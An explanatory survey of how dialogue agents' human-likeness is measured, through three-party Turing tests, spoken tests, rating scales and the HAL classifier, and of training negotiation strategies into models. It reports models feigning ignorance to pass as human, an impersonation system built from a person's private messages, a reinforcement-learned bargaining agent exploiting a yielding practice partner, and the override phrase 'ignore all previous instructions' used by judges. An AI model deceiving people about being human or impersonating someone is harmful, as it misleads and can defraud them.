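# Measuring human-likeness in dialogue agents and transferring negotiation strategies between models

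## What human-likeness and strategy transfer mean

A dialogue agent is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, and companies and researchers use them to bargain over prices, persuade, and play the part of people in simulations. Researchers want to measure an agent's human-likeness, which is how closely its conversation matches that of people. They also study strategy transfer, which means moving a way of negotiating into a model, either from records of human bargaining or from another model.

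### A bicycle worth between $60 and $100

Someone is selling a used bicycle. The buyer would pay at most $100, and the seller would accept at least $60. These limits are their reservation prices, and each side knows only its own. The buyer offers $65, and the seller asks for $95. The buyer goes up to $70, the seller comes down to $85, the buyer proposes $75, and the seller accepts. Each proposed price is an offer, and each move toward the other side is a concession. The buyer conceded $5 twice, and the seller conceded $10 twice, the second time by accepting $75. The other side in a negotiation, human or model, is the counterparty.

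The bicycle is worth $40 more to the buyer than to the seller, a difference called the surplus. A price of $75 gives the buyer $25 of it and the seller $15. Any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum leaves both better off than no sale, so they are bargaining only over how to split the surplus. But a greedy offer can end the talks and leave both with none of it.

Utility is the numerical value of an outcome to one party. For the bicycle, it can be measured in dollars, with $25 for the buyer, $15 for the seller, and zero for both if the talks fail. Researchers often pick other scales, which makes their scores hard to compare. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 6,682 typed negotiations in which paid online workers haggled over items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. They set the buyer's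 utility at 1 for the buyer's private target price, the seller's at 1 for the listing price, and both at zero halfway between the two prices. In one dialogue, a television listed at $275 sold for $225 to a buyer whose target was $192. On that scale the buyer scored about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2, although the seller had agreed readily. The seller's negative score means that the price was below the midpoint, not that the seller took a loss.

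Many experiments have agents negotiate several issues at once. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which two campers might divide food, water and firewood. Each camper has their own point values, say 5 for a unit of food, 4 for water and 3 for firewood, so two units of food and one of water come to 14 points. Neither sees the other's values, so each has to work them out from the conversation. If their priorities differ, a swap can raise both totals, which haggling over a single price cannot do.

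### Three meanings of human-likeness

Passing as human means that people cannot tell the agent from a person, which is the standard of the Turing test. Matching human behaviour means that the agent's actions have the same statistical pattern as people's. Over many bicycle sales, its opening offers, concessions, final prices and failed deals would be about as frequent and varied as people's. Seeming human is about the impression the agent leaves on its user. A customer may know that the seller is a program and still find it warm, or stubborn in a familiar way.

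An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose human buyers pay $75 for the bicycle on average. An agent that offers $75 in its first message and repeats that offer until the seller accepts matches the human average, but people tend to open lower and raise their offers. The agent also fails to match the spread of human prices if some people end up paying $65 and others $90. A different agent might match human offers to the dollar but still be recognizable as a machine because it writes four tidy paragraphs around each one.

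One laboratory experiment produced something close to the first case. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each player with private values for most of the colours. Groups of language-model agents then played from the same starting positions. In the three-colour version, groups running on OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) captured 62% of the largest possible surplus, and groups of people captured 59%. They traded differently, though. The people mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered, while the agents tended to give more than they requested, occasionally five chips for one, and the other agents usually accepted. The totals alone would hide this difference and make GPT-4o look like a fair substitute for a human trader. No person traded with an agent in this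 experiment, so the 62% depended on counterparties who were just as generous.

Agents that seem similarly human can also behave differently. He et al. asked workers to chat with various agents and then rate, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour, which measures how human an agent seems. Two agents that had learned from the same human dialogues scored 3.0 and 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet one finished its chats in about 8 messages on average and the other in 14, while pairs of people took about 10. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that play the user's side of a conversation, reports that a model's text can be hard for a judge to tell from a person's even when its vocabulary is unlike people's.

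Developers can also train models directly to seem human. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, extracted conversational traits from contrasting dialogues, combined them into a single score and trained models to raise it. Human evaluators then perceived the trained model as human-like more often. This is good evidence that the model seems human, but it doesn't show whether its replies vary the way people's do.

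### Strategy and wording

A strategy, which researchers also call a policy, is a rule that picks the next move based on the state of the conversation. The rule may be explicit, such as "always split the difference", or exist only as tendencies that a model has learned. A tactic is a single recognisable move within a strategy, such as a threat or an apology. Wording is how the agent phrases the move.

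The bicycle buyer could write "Could you do $75? It's all I have on me." or "I am prepared to offer $75." The messages differ in tone but make the same move. He et al. built agents that represent such moves as short codes, so both messages become propose(price=75). One component translated each incoming message into a code, a second chose the next code, and a third found a suitable sentence among those that people had written. Because the second component worked only with codes, the researchers could replace the strategy and keep the language. One version of the agent split the difference, so with the buyer at $65 and the seller at $95, it would counter with $80.

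Strategy and wording are not always clearly distinct. Some human buyers on the Craigslist task pleaded for a lower price with stories of a sick mother or a daughter's job. The code records the price but not the story, though a seller may well respond to the story. Whether an appeal to sympathy counts as strategy or wording therefore depends on how much detail the researcher's codes preserve.

Strategy transfer means training a model to make the moves its source would make in the same position. If the source usually raises its offer by $5 when a seller asks for $85, the trained model should do the same, even if it words the offer differently. A model may learn a tough bargainer's phrases and still give in at the next message, so a test of transfer has to compare offers and concessions as well as wording.

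### How a model writes a reply, and what training changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts the next token from the text so far, adds a token, and repeats the process with the longer text (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Each prediction is a set of probabilities. After "I can do $", for example, the model might give 75 a probability of 40% and 70 a probability of 30%. These probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an ordinary model, the same process produces both the price and the polite wording around it, so training on one can easily disturb the other.

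Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example responses. At each position, it raises the probability of the token that appears there in the example. Lambert (2025) calls this a per-token update in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When the examples are records of human bargaining, the model shifts toward what an average person would write next, so it learns from average people's poor deals as well as their good ones.

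In reinforcement learning, the model produces a reply or a whole negotiation, a scoring rule grades it, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. No example shows the model how to score well, so it can learn odd behaviour. When He and colleagues rewarded one of their agents for its own utility, it learned to name a price and refuse to change it. The agent had practised against a model that often gave in after a few refusals, but real people got annoyed. It reached agreement in 22% of its chats with people, compared with 91% for pairs of people, and was rated 2.8 for human behaviour, compared with 4.3 for people.

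Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and then scores the responses of the model being trained. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, while a fixed reference model limits how far the trained model can move from it. DPO optimises only the gap, and Lambert points out that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling further.

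*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why training on human preferences may make a model less human-like. If half of all bicycle sellers answer curtly and half kindly, and readers prefer the kind answers, a model that learns the preference will be kind nearly every time. No population of sellers behaves like that. The researchers tested the idea on answers that people had written and other people had voted on, using the 2024-era models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Giving the popular answers more weight in training lowered the probability that the models assigned to unseen human answers, compared with weighting all answers equally. Giving the unpopular answers more weight also lowered it, so the cause seems to be favouring any part of the human range over the rest. DPO had the same effect when it started from a model already fitted to human answers.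 It brought the model closer to people's preferences but further from what people write.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers training adjusts, and it works with any of the methods above. It freezes the original large weight matrices and, for each one, trains a pair of small matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair with an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8 has 65,536, or 1/256 as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers than full fine-tuning of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

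This saving need not reduce quality. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the small matrices. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough to match it. Negotiation datasets are small by these standards, and the whole Craigslist collection has roughly 950,000 tokens. LoRA is therefore probably adequate for most attempts to teach a model from such records, though the experiments did not include bargaining.

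In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes complete responses and the student learns to reproduce them, which is supervised fine-tuning on machine-written text. Lambert also describes an on-policy version, in which the student writes the responses and each token is scored using the teacher's probabilities. The student then gets feedback in situations that its own mistakes lead to. In negotiation, these would include the moment after a careless early concession, which a good teacher's transcripts might never contain.

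### Who wants a human-like agent

Social scientists want agents that can stand in for people. Yuan and colleagues list simulated survey respondents and re-runs of behavioural experiments among the current uses. These agents need to match human behaviour, including the disagreement among people. An agent that passes as human in every conversation would still be useless for a survey if it gave the same answer every time.

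Negotiation courses usually rely on small, instructor-led seminars with role-play, which are expensive and reach few people. *ACE* (2024) describes a coaching system that pairs a simulated counterparty with feedback on the learner's errors. Its error categories are based on instructors' practice and were applied to business students' negotiations. People who used the system learned more than people who negotiated without the coaching. The simulated counterparty should resist about as much as a person would, or learners will pick up habits that fail with real sellers.

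The commercial demand comes largely from testing and training assistants. Human testers are scarce, so developers use a user simulator, a model that plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the assistants under test succeeded more often with them than with people. These flaws also affect training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that the simulator shapes the final assistant by determining which user behaviours the assistant encounters while it learns.

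Many users don't need an agent that seems human. Someone who sends an agent to bargain wants a good deal, and the counterparty can know that it is software. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu et al. (2026) gave 243 participants in three-person bargaining games access to an AI adviser, a coach, or a delegate that acted for them, and none of those roles depends on passing as a person. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes agents entering procurement and contracting, where the same holds. In the chip game of Qian and colleagues, the best trader was a purpose-built statistical program that behaved nothing like the human players. It asked for more chips than it gave, and it captured 74–80% of the possible surplus even though its offers were often rejected. Qian and colleagues doubt that the approach would carry over to dealings that rest on trust, and their game suited it well because values were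 fixed and there was no conversation.

There are also reasons not to make agents human-like. Yuan and colleagues warn that models that reproduce human behaviour more faithfully raise concerns about impersonation and manipulation. Human habits may also be a poor guide to bargaining. Negotiation theorists have long advised people to be warm toward the counterparty and firm about their own interests, but Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, observe that few people manage to be very warm and very dominant at once, even when instructed to. They argue that an agent can do both throughout a negotiation, even against a hostile counterparty. They say it is still unclear whether a human counterparty would find such an agent skilful or unnatural.

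## Tests in which people judge who is human

The most direct way to measure human-likeness is to have people talk to an agent and judge whether it is a person, which tests how well the agent passes as human. Most such tests derive from the imitation game, now called the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

### Turing's game with two witnesses, and with one

Turing began with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and has to decide which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the numbers in the often-quoted pass mark, 70% after five minutes, come from a separate prediction about machines around the year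 2000.

In the usual modern version, a judge chats with a person in one window and a model in another, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. After questioning them, the judge picks the one they think is the person. The model's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the model. A win rate of 50% means the judges did no better than chance.

Many researchers have used a simpler two-party version, in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human, with no second witness for comparison. Someone chatting with a bicycle seller who writes "lol no, 85 is my lowest" has to rely on a general idea of how sellers type, whereas a second window would show how a real seller answered the same question. The judge also doesn't know the base rate, the proportion of witnesses who are human. A judge who decides that every witness is human gives every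 machine a perfect score, whereas a judge with two witnesses knows that exactly one is human.

The largest two-party test was the online game "Human or Not?", which Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023. More than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, give 62% for games against a bot. They also note that some human players imitated an AI for fun, which is a reason to distrust these figures. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a more controlled two-party test with five-minute chats, in which judges took GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for a person 54% of the time.

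### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave newer models the harder version of the test. They released their first results in 2025, and the paper published in May 2026 adds a longer experiment.

The original experiment had 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Each participant judged four games and was the human witness in four others. Judges saw both chats on a split screen and wrote the first message in each. The software delayed the models' replies according to message length, so that judges could not identify them by their speed. The median conversation had only 8 messages.

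The models were GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) and Llama-3.1-405B (Meta, July 2024), and each ran with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions the human players received. The persona prompt added a character to play, a fairly introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose these models and this persona after trying seven models and five prompts, so the results show what a well-prepared model can do.

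| Witness | Games | Win rate, all judges | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 254 | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 247 | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 123 | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 141 | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 125 | 21% | 17% | 25% |

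ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, served as a check on the judges. If they had clicked at random, every witness would have scored about 50%, and a model could have "passed" without resembling a person. ELIZA scored 23%, so most judges must have been paying attention.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a prompt undermines the result, because every AI system needs some instruction and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Hasan and colleagues have since used the published transcripts to build the trait score they use to train models.

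### What judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like the ones about chess and arithmetic that Turing imagined interrogators asking.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because models are trained on so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind.

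Judges most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style of writing. They were more often right when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or something the witness didn't know. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. The students did better than the online workers, and Jones and Bergen suggest that sharing a campus with the human witness helped them. Most students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

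### A newer model, in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the three-party test in Finland in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs sharply from the written language. They also changed how the persona was made. Instead of writing it themselves, they described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists. This newer model could therefore work out what would seem human, at least when asked.

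In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Colloquial language misled them most. In 23 rounds of questioning, a judge cited it as a sign of a human author, and only 2 of those judgements were correct, while 15 were wrong. One judge picked the model as the human after it left out a comma and used a slangy verb form. Judges did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models. The software helped the model by instructing it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue.

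*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) extended the test to group conversations that mixed 17 people with 19 language models. Every participant acted as both judge and witness, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

### Imitating a particular person

All of these models had to resemble some plausible human. In the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues introduced in November 2026, the impersonator has to pass as a specific person to a judge who knows them.

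The judge, the target and the impersonator share a chat room for up to ten minutes and discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", which would end the game at once. To get a human baseline, the researchers first had ten groups of three friends play with no AI involved. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds.

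The AI impersonator ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and imitated the study's lead author. For each reply, the software retrieved the 50 most relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages from the author's private conversations. The prompt also contained a personality test, notes on writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The researchers did not train the model further, so a fraudster with someone's message history could build something similar.

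Twenty of the author's friends played without knowing that an AI was involved. Judges picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed against a friend who was also imitating the author. They picked the real author over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. The author was typing in two games at once during those 20 rounds, which may have made him less convincing.

Friends mostly detected the AI because it exaggerated the author's habits. One noticed too many emojis, and another saw "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third had insulted the supposed author and found it suspicious that he didn't push back. Asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

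### How much a win rate proves

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of 254 games, 58 more than the 127 expected if the judges had been guessing. The standard error, or how much such a count typically varies by chance, is half the square root of 254, about 8 games. The difference is therefore about 7.3 standard errors. Guessing would produce a difference this large less than once in a trillion experiments.

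That calculation treats the games as independent. No judge met this version of GPT-4.5 twice, but the same person could be the human witness in several games, and the model might have won several times because that person seemed robotic. Even if this overlap made the 254 games equivalent to only a quarter as many independent ones, the result would still be 3.6 standard errors above chance.

The Personal Imitation Game's 7 wins in 10 is a similar percentage but much weaker evidence. Guessing would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, 34% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

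Ten rounds are too few to show that the AI and the friends were equally good impersonators. The AI would have needed at least nine wins for a p-value below 0.05. Even if its true win rate were 70%, it would win that many only about 15% of the time, so the experiment would usually miss a large advantage. Wellyanto and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89%, which is roughly the range of true win rates that fit the data. They treat the result as only suggestive.

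The Finnish "pass" has the same weakness. Of the 33 judges who decided, 17 were right, and the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 67%. The experiment therefore can't rule out that judges are right two times in three, which would make them fairly good at spotting the model. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, but a smaller experiment makes that rule easier to satisfy. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to fall within a narrow band. For a band of 45% to 55%, the experiment would need nearly 400 games even if the judges split exactly evenly.

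Judges took the persona-prompted GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far above the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every verdict would therefore have made them right 73% of the time, so they had evidently noticed a real difference between the model and people but took it for a sign of humanity. GPT-4.5 convinced most judges that it was human, even though it could be distinguished from the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges comparing each witness with their own idea of a person, which some real people fit better than others. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they, too, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

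### Fallible judges, feigned ignorance and short games

Critics have long warned that people see humanity in very simple programs, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. Judges chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, which gives these critics some support. Rahimov and colleagues blame the set-up, noting that Jones and Bergen did not quiz participants on the instructions or pay a bonus for correct answers, and that participants kept switching between the roles of judge and witness. Jones and Bergen reply that many judges who chose ELIZA had a reason, such as thinking that an AI would not be so rude.

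Careless judging also can't explain GPT-4.5's result, because guessing pulls a win rate toward 50%. If a quarter of the verdicts had been guesses, the model would have had to win about 81% of the rest. Carelessness is a bigger problem for scores near 50%, such as Llama's 45% among students, because it could hide the judges' ability to tell the model from a human.

Better conditions may still produce better judges. Rahimov and colleagues tested the same models in a two-minute chat with one witness and in a five-minute game with two. The game also included a quiz and a bonus for both humans if the judge was right. An off-the-shelf model could pass the two-minute test but failed the five-minute one. Since the researchers changed the length, format and incentives together, it is unclear which mattered.

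Critics also object that the test rewards a model for hiding its abilities. A witness who instantly multiplies two long numbers looks like a machine, so a capable model has to pretend it can't. Jones and Bergen largely accept this and conclude that the test measures human-likeness rather than intelligence. They deny that simple tricks are enough to pass, because a model has to seem more human than about half of the people it is compared with. The Finnish games weaken that reply, because slang and a missing comma were enough to convince some judges, regardless of the content of the answers. Passing may therefore be weak evidence that an agent reasons or bargains like a person.

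Five minutes is also short, so the published version of Jones and Bergen's work adds a 15-minute repeat. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the repeat used GPT-5. Conversations had nearly three times as many messages, and across 396 games GPT-5 won 59%, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each.

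Rahimov and colleagues cite a contrary result from a three-party test by Temtsin and colleagues (2025), which had no time limit and in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo is an older model, though, and Jones and Bergen's judges also identified GPT-4o easily when it had only the minimal prompt. The extra time may therefore have mattered less than the model and its instructions. None of these experiments covers interactions that last for days, as many real negotiations do.

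### Spoken conversation

Models have done much worse at passing as human in spoken tests than in typed chats, which hide the voice. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that take in speech and answer in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded conversations with them in a studio, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. By September 2025, 397 people had listened to such recordings, mixed with conversations between humans, and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was a person.

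No system passed. Listeners judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and judged real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Because listeners heard one conversation at a time, these figures for real people are a better benchmark than 50%. The researchers also made the test easier for the systems by evening out the pauses, discarding recordings in which a system said it was an AI, and removing many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate.

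To find out why the systems failed, the researchers had people rate the recordings from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities. The systems came close to humans on logical coherence, remembering what had been said, and pronunciation. They did badly on rhythm, intonation and stress, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Their voices conveyed even less emotion than their words. They also agreed and apologised too much. For example, a system might call a plan to spend five days in Korea a fantastic choice. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Jones and Bergen did not find this difference for text.

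Unlike the typed tests, this one used voice, and the listeners could not ask questions. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier. The test shows that those systems sounded artificial, but not how well a current one would do in a live call.

### Rating scales

A forced choice records which witness the judge picked, but the 18 ratings show how human the other one seemed and in what way. A forced choice is also useless when users already know that they are talking to a program, as they do with most customer service bots. Rating scales still work there because they measure how human the agent seems.

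In *The right kind of human-like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) used answers from 373 participants to develop scales for text-based agents. They divide perceived human-likeness into appearance, capacity and personality. Capacity covers the apparent ability to communicate, think, choose, and feel or desire. Personality covers competence, warmth and morality. A bot that sells bicycles might score high on communication and competence but low on feeling, and a single verdict of "machine" would hide that difference. Ischen and colleagues recommend combining direct measures of human-likeness with indirect ones based on qualities like these, because the two capture different judgements.

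A rating has no correct answer to check it against, so it needs a human baseline even more than a forced choice does. He et al. could tell that their haggling agent's rating was low because workers had also rated human partners on the same question. If a shop reports only that its chatbot scored 3.5 out of 5, readers can't tell how close that is to a human sales assistant's score, which might be 3.6 or 4.8.

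## Automatic scores of human-likeness

Jones and Bergen needed hundreds of participants for their test, and developers can't recruit that many for every version of a model. Many therefore use a program to judge human-likeness instead.

To compute most automatic scores, researchers give a judge some conversations from people and some from a model. The judge may be a classifier, which is trained on labelled examples to distinguish human text from machine text, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to label or rate conversations. For each conversation, the judge produces a label or a number, such as 0.8 for an 80% probability that a person wrote it. The model's score is either the judge's average confidence that the model's text is human or the judge's error rate.

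Automatic scores of human-likeness mostly measure how well a model's text matches human text statistically. A classifier can detect a slight overuse of long words that no person would notice, so a model can pass as human and still score very poorly.

### Accuracy, AUC and the distance from 50%

Accuracy is the share of conversations that the judge labels correctly. If half of them are human, guessing gives 50%, so accuracy should be compared with 50%. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of people's bicycle negotiations and 80% of a model's. It then labels 80% of the human conversations as human, but only 20% of the model's. People therefore produce conversations that get the human label 60 percentage points more often than the model does, which is twice the 30-point distance between 80% and 50%. A better classifier might reveal a larger difference. An accuracy of 50% shows much less,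 because the classifier may be bad at telling the two apart.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the judge calls a conversation human. The ROC curve shows how the rates of correct and mistaken "human" labels change with the threshold. The area under it, the ROC AUC, is the probability that a random human conversation gets a higher score than a random machine one. Suppose three human conversations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three machine ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The human conversation scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge would label four of the six conversations correctly, an accuracy of 67%.

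An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that they do no better than chance. An AUC far below 0.5 also shows a difference between the groups, as GPT-4.5's 73% win rate did.

### How HAL turns transcripts into a score

To build the HAL score, published in January 2026, Hasan and colleagues started with transcripts of 1,116 of Jones and Bergen's games. They dropped games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557. The human judges had picked the real person in 54.6% of these.

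Those judges had explained their choices, but the explanations were inconsistent and often wrong. Hasan and colleagues instead gave each pair of conversations to several language models and asked which witness was human, along with three to five general statements explaining the choice. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 64.8%, so they used its reasons. The exercise produced 2,735 statements. A clustering program sorted these into 53 groups by meaning, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."

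GPT-5 then read one conversation at a time and rated the witness from 1 to 5 on every trait. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these ratings. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) that the witness is human. On games held out of training, it was right 77.5% of the time, and 77.1% when the researchers kept only the 16 traits with the largest weights. HAL's score is the sum *s* for those 16 traits.

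The regression beat GPT-5's own verdicts, even though GPT-5 compared both witnesses directly and was told that exactly one was human. The regression's advantage was that it was fitted to the correct answers, which showed whether each trait indicated a human or an AI. This advantage is clearest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. It picked the human in only 40.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, yet a regression on its trait ratings was right 73.9% of the time. Its ratings captured real differences that its verdicts often got backwards. All the trait-based figures may be slightly too high, because the traits came from the same 557 games.

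### Why humour counts against a witness

These are some of the 16 weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 |
| Typos and uneven punctuation | +0.71 |
| Lower-case texting style | +0.47 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | +0.34 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

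One extra point for brevity roughly quadruples the odds that the witness is human. One extra point for natural phrasing roughly halves those odds, although GPT-5 had proposed natural phrasing as a sign of a human.

Hasan and colleagues don't explain the negative weights. Part of the reason is probably that some of the models in the games were playing the slangy young character from the persona prompt. If they overdid it, slang, jokes and niche references would be signs of a machine.

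Each weight also describes the effect of one trait when the others stay the same. Brief, casual messages usually sound natural, so the weight for brevity may already include most of the information in natural phrasing. Among witnesses who are equally brief and casual, the one with smoother phrasing may more often be the model. Some of the traits may also not have been signs of a human at all, because GPT-5 chose the wrong witness in about 35% of games, and the reasons it gave in those games were based on a machine's messages.

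The weights are therefore best read as describing how these particular people differ from these particular models. Hasan and colleagues did check the score on other data, using 73 medical conversations with human actors as patients and 73 with an AI patient. The actors scored 3.0 points higher on average. This was an easy test, though, because the AI patient was an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Its messages averaged 25 words and the actors' averaged 20, which favored the actors because brevity has the largest weight in the score.

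### Training models to raise the score

For the training data, eight language models wrote conversations between a doctor and an invented patient, about seven for each of 1,800 patients. GPT-5 rated the patient's side. When two conversations about the same patient differed enough in score, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example and the other became the rejected example. Hasan and colleagues used 7,175 such pairs to train seven open-weight models with DPO. Real people influenced the training only through the 16 weights, because language models wrote all the conversations.

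The models' scores rose, but most stayed below zero, so the classifier would still have labeled them as machines. The researchers attribute the low scores to the change of subject from casual chat to medicine.

69 participants played the doctor, talked to two simulated patients side by side, and chose the one that felt more human. A hesitant choice counted as three quarters of a win and a tie as half. Over 326 comparisons, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.8%, the untrained version 53.6%, and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%.

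GPT-4o-mini clearly came last, but the benefit of the training is less certain. Each win rate combines a model's results against both other models, and the totals imply that only 108 comparisons were between the trained and untrained models. By a rough calculation, the 8-point gap between their combined win rates is less than two standard errors. Hasan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The comparison also included no human patient, so it doesn't measure how close the trained model came to a person.

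Because the score consists of readable traits, the researchers could see which ones the training had changed. Brevity changed the most. The trained model's ratings also became more alike on several traits, including brevity and follow-up questions, but more varied on a few others, such as slang. A simulator in which nearly every patient is curt would give doctors poor practice. Hasan and colleagues call these observations inconclusive, but Yuan and colleagues also found that preference training moved models away from what people write.

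### Imitating people on social media

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) examined how much harder AI text becomes to detect with better prompts and training. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, to distinguish these replies from human ones.

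With the usual method, which is to describe the user's persona in the prompt, the classifier's accuracy never fell below 85%. Adding ten of the user's real replies to the prompt lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding related posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points. The persona description had little effect and sometimes made detection easier.

Fine-tuning on human replies made several assistant-trained models harder to detect, but it made some others easier to detect, especially those without assistant training. Models without that training were generally harder to detect before fine-tuning. Size didn't help, as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did no better than much smaller models.

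Finally, the researchers had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that a second classifier rated most likely to be human. This lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy to between 70% and 80%. Hashtags and emojis became less useful for telling human and model replies apart on X, and average word length became the best clue on all three platforms. The level of hostility in the replies still helped distinguish the models from people.

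Choosing among 20 replies also revealed a conflict between sounding human and matching what the user said. Pagan and colleagues measured similarity of meaning by converting each reply to a list of numbers and comparing it with the list for the user's actual reply, with 1 as the closest possible match. On Bluesky, the median similarity with a persona prompt was 0.36. Choosing the most similar of the 20 replies raised it to 0.51, but choosing the most human-sounding one lowered it to 0.32. The two methods picked the same reply only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

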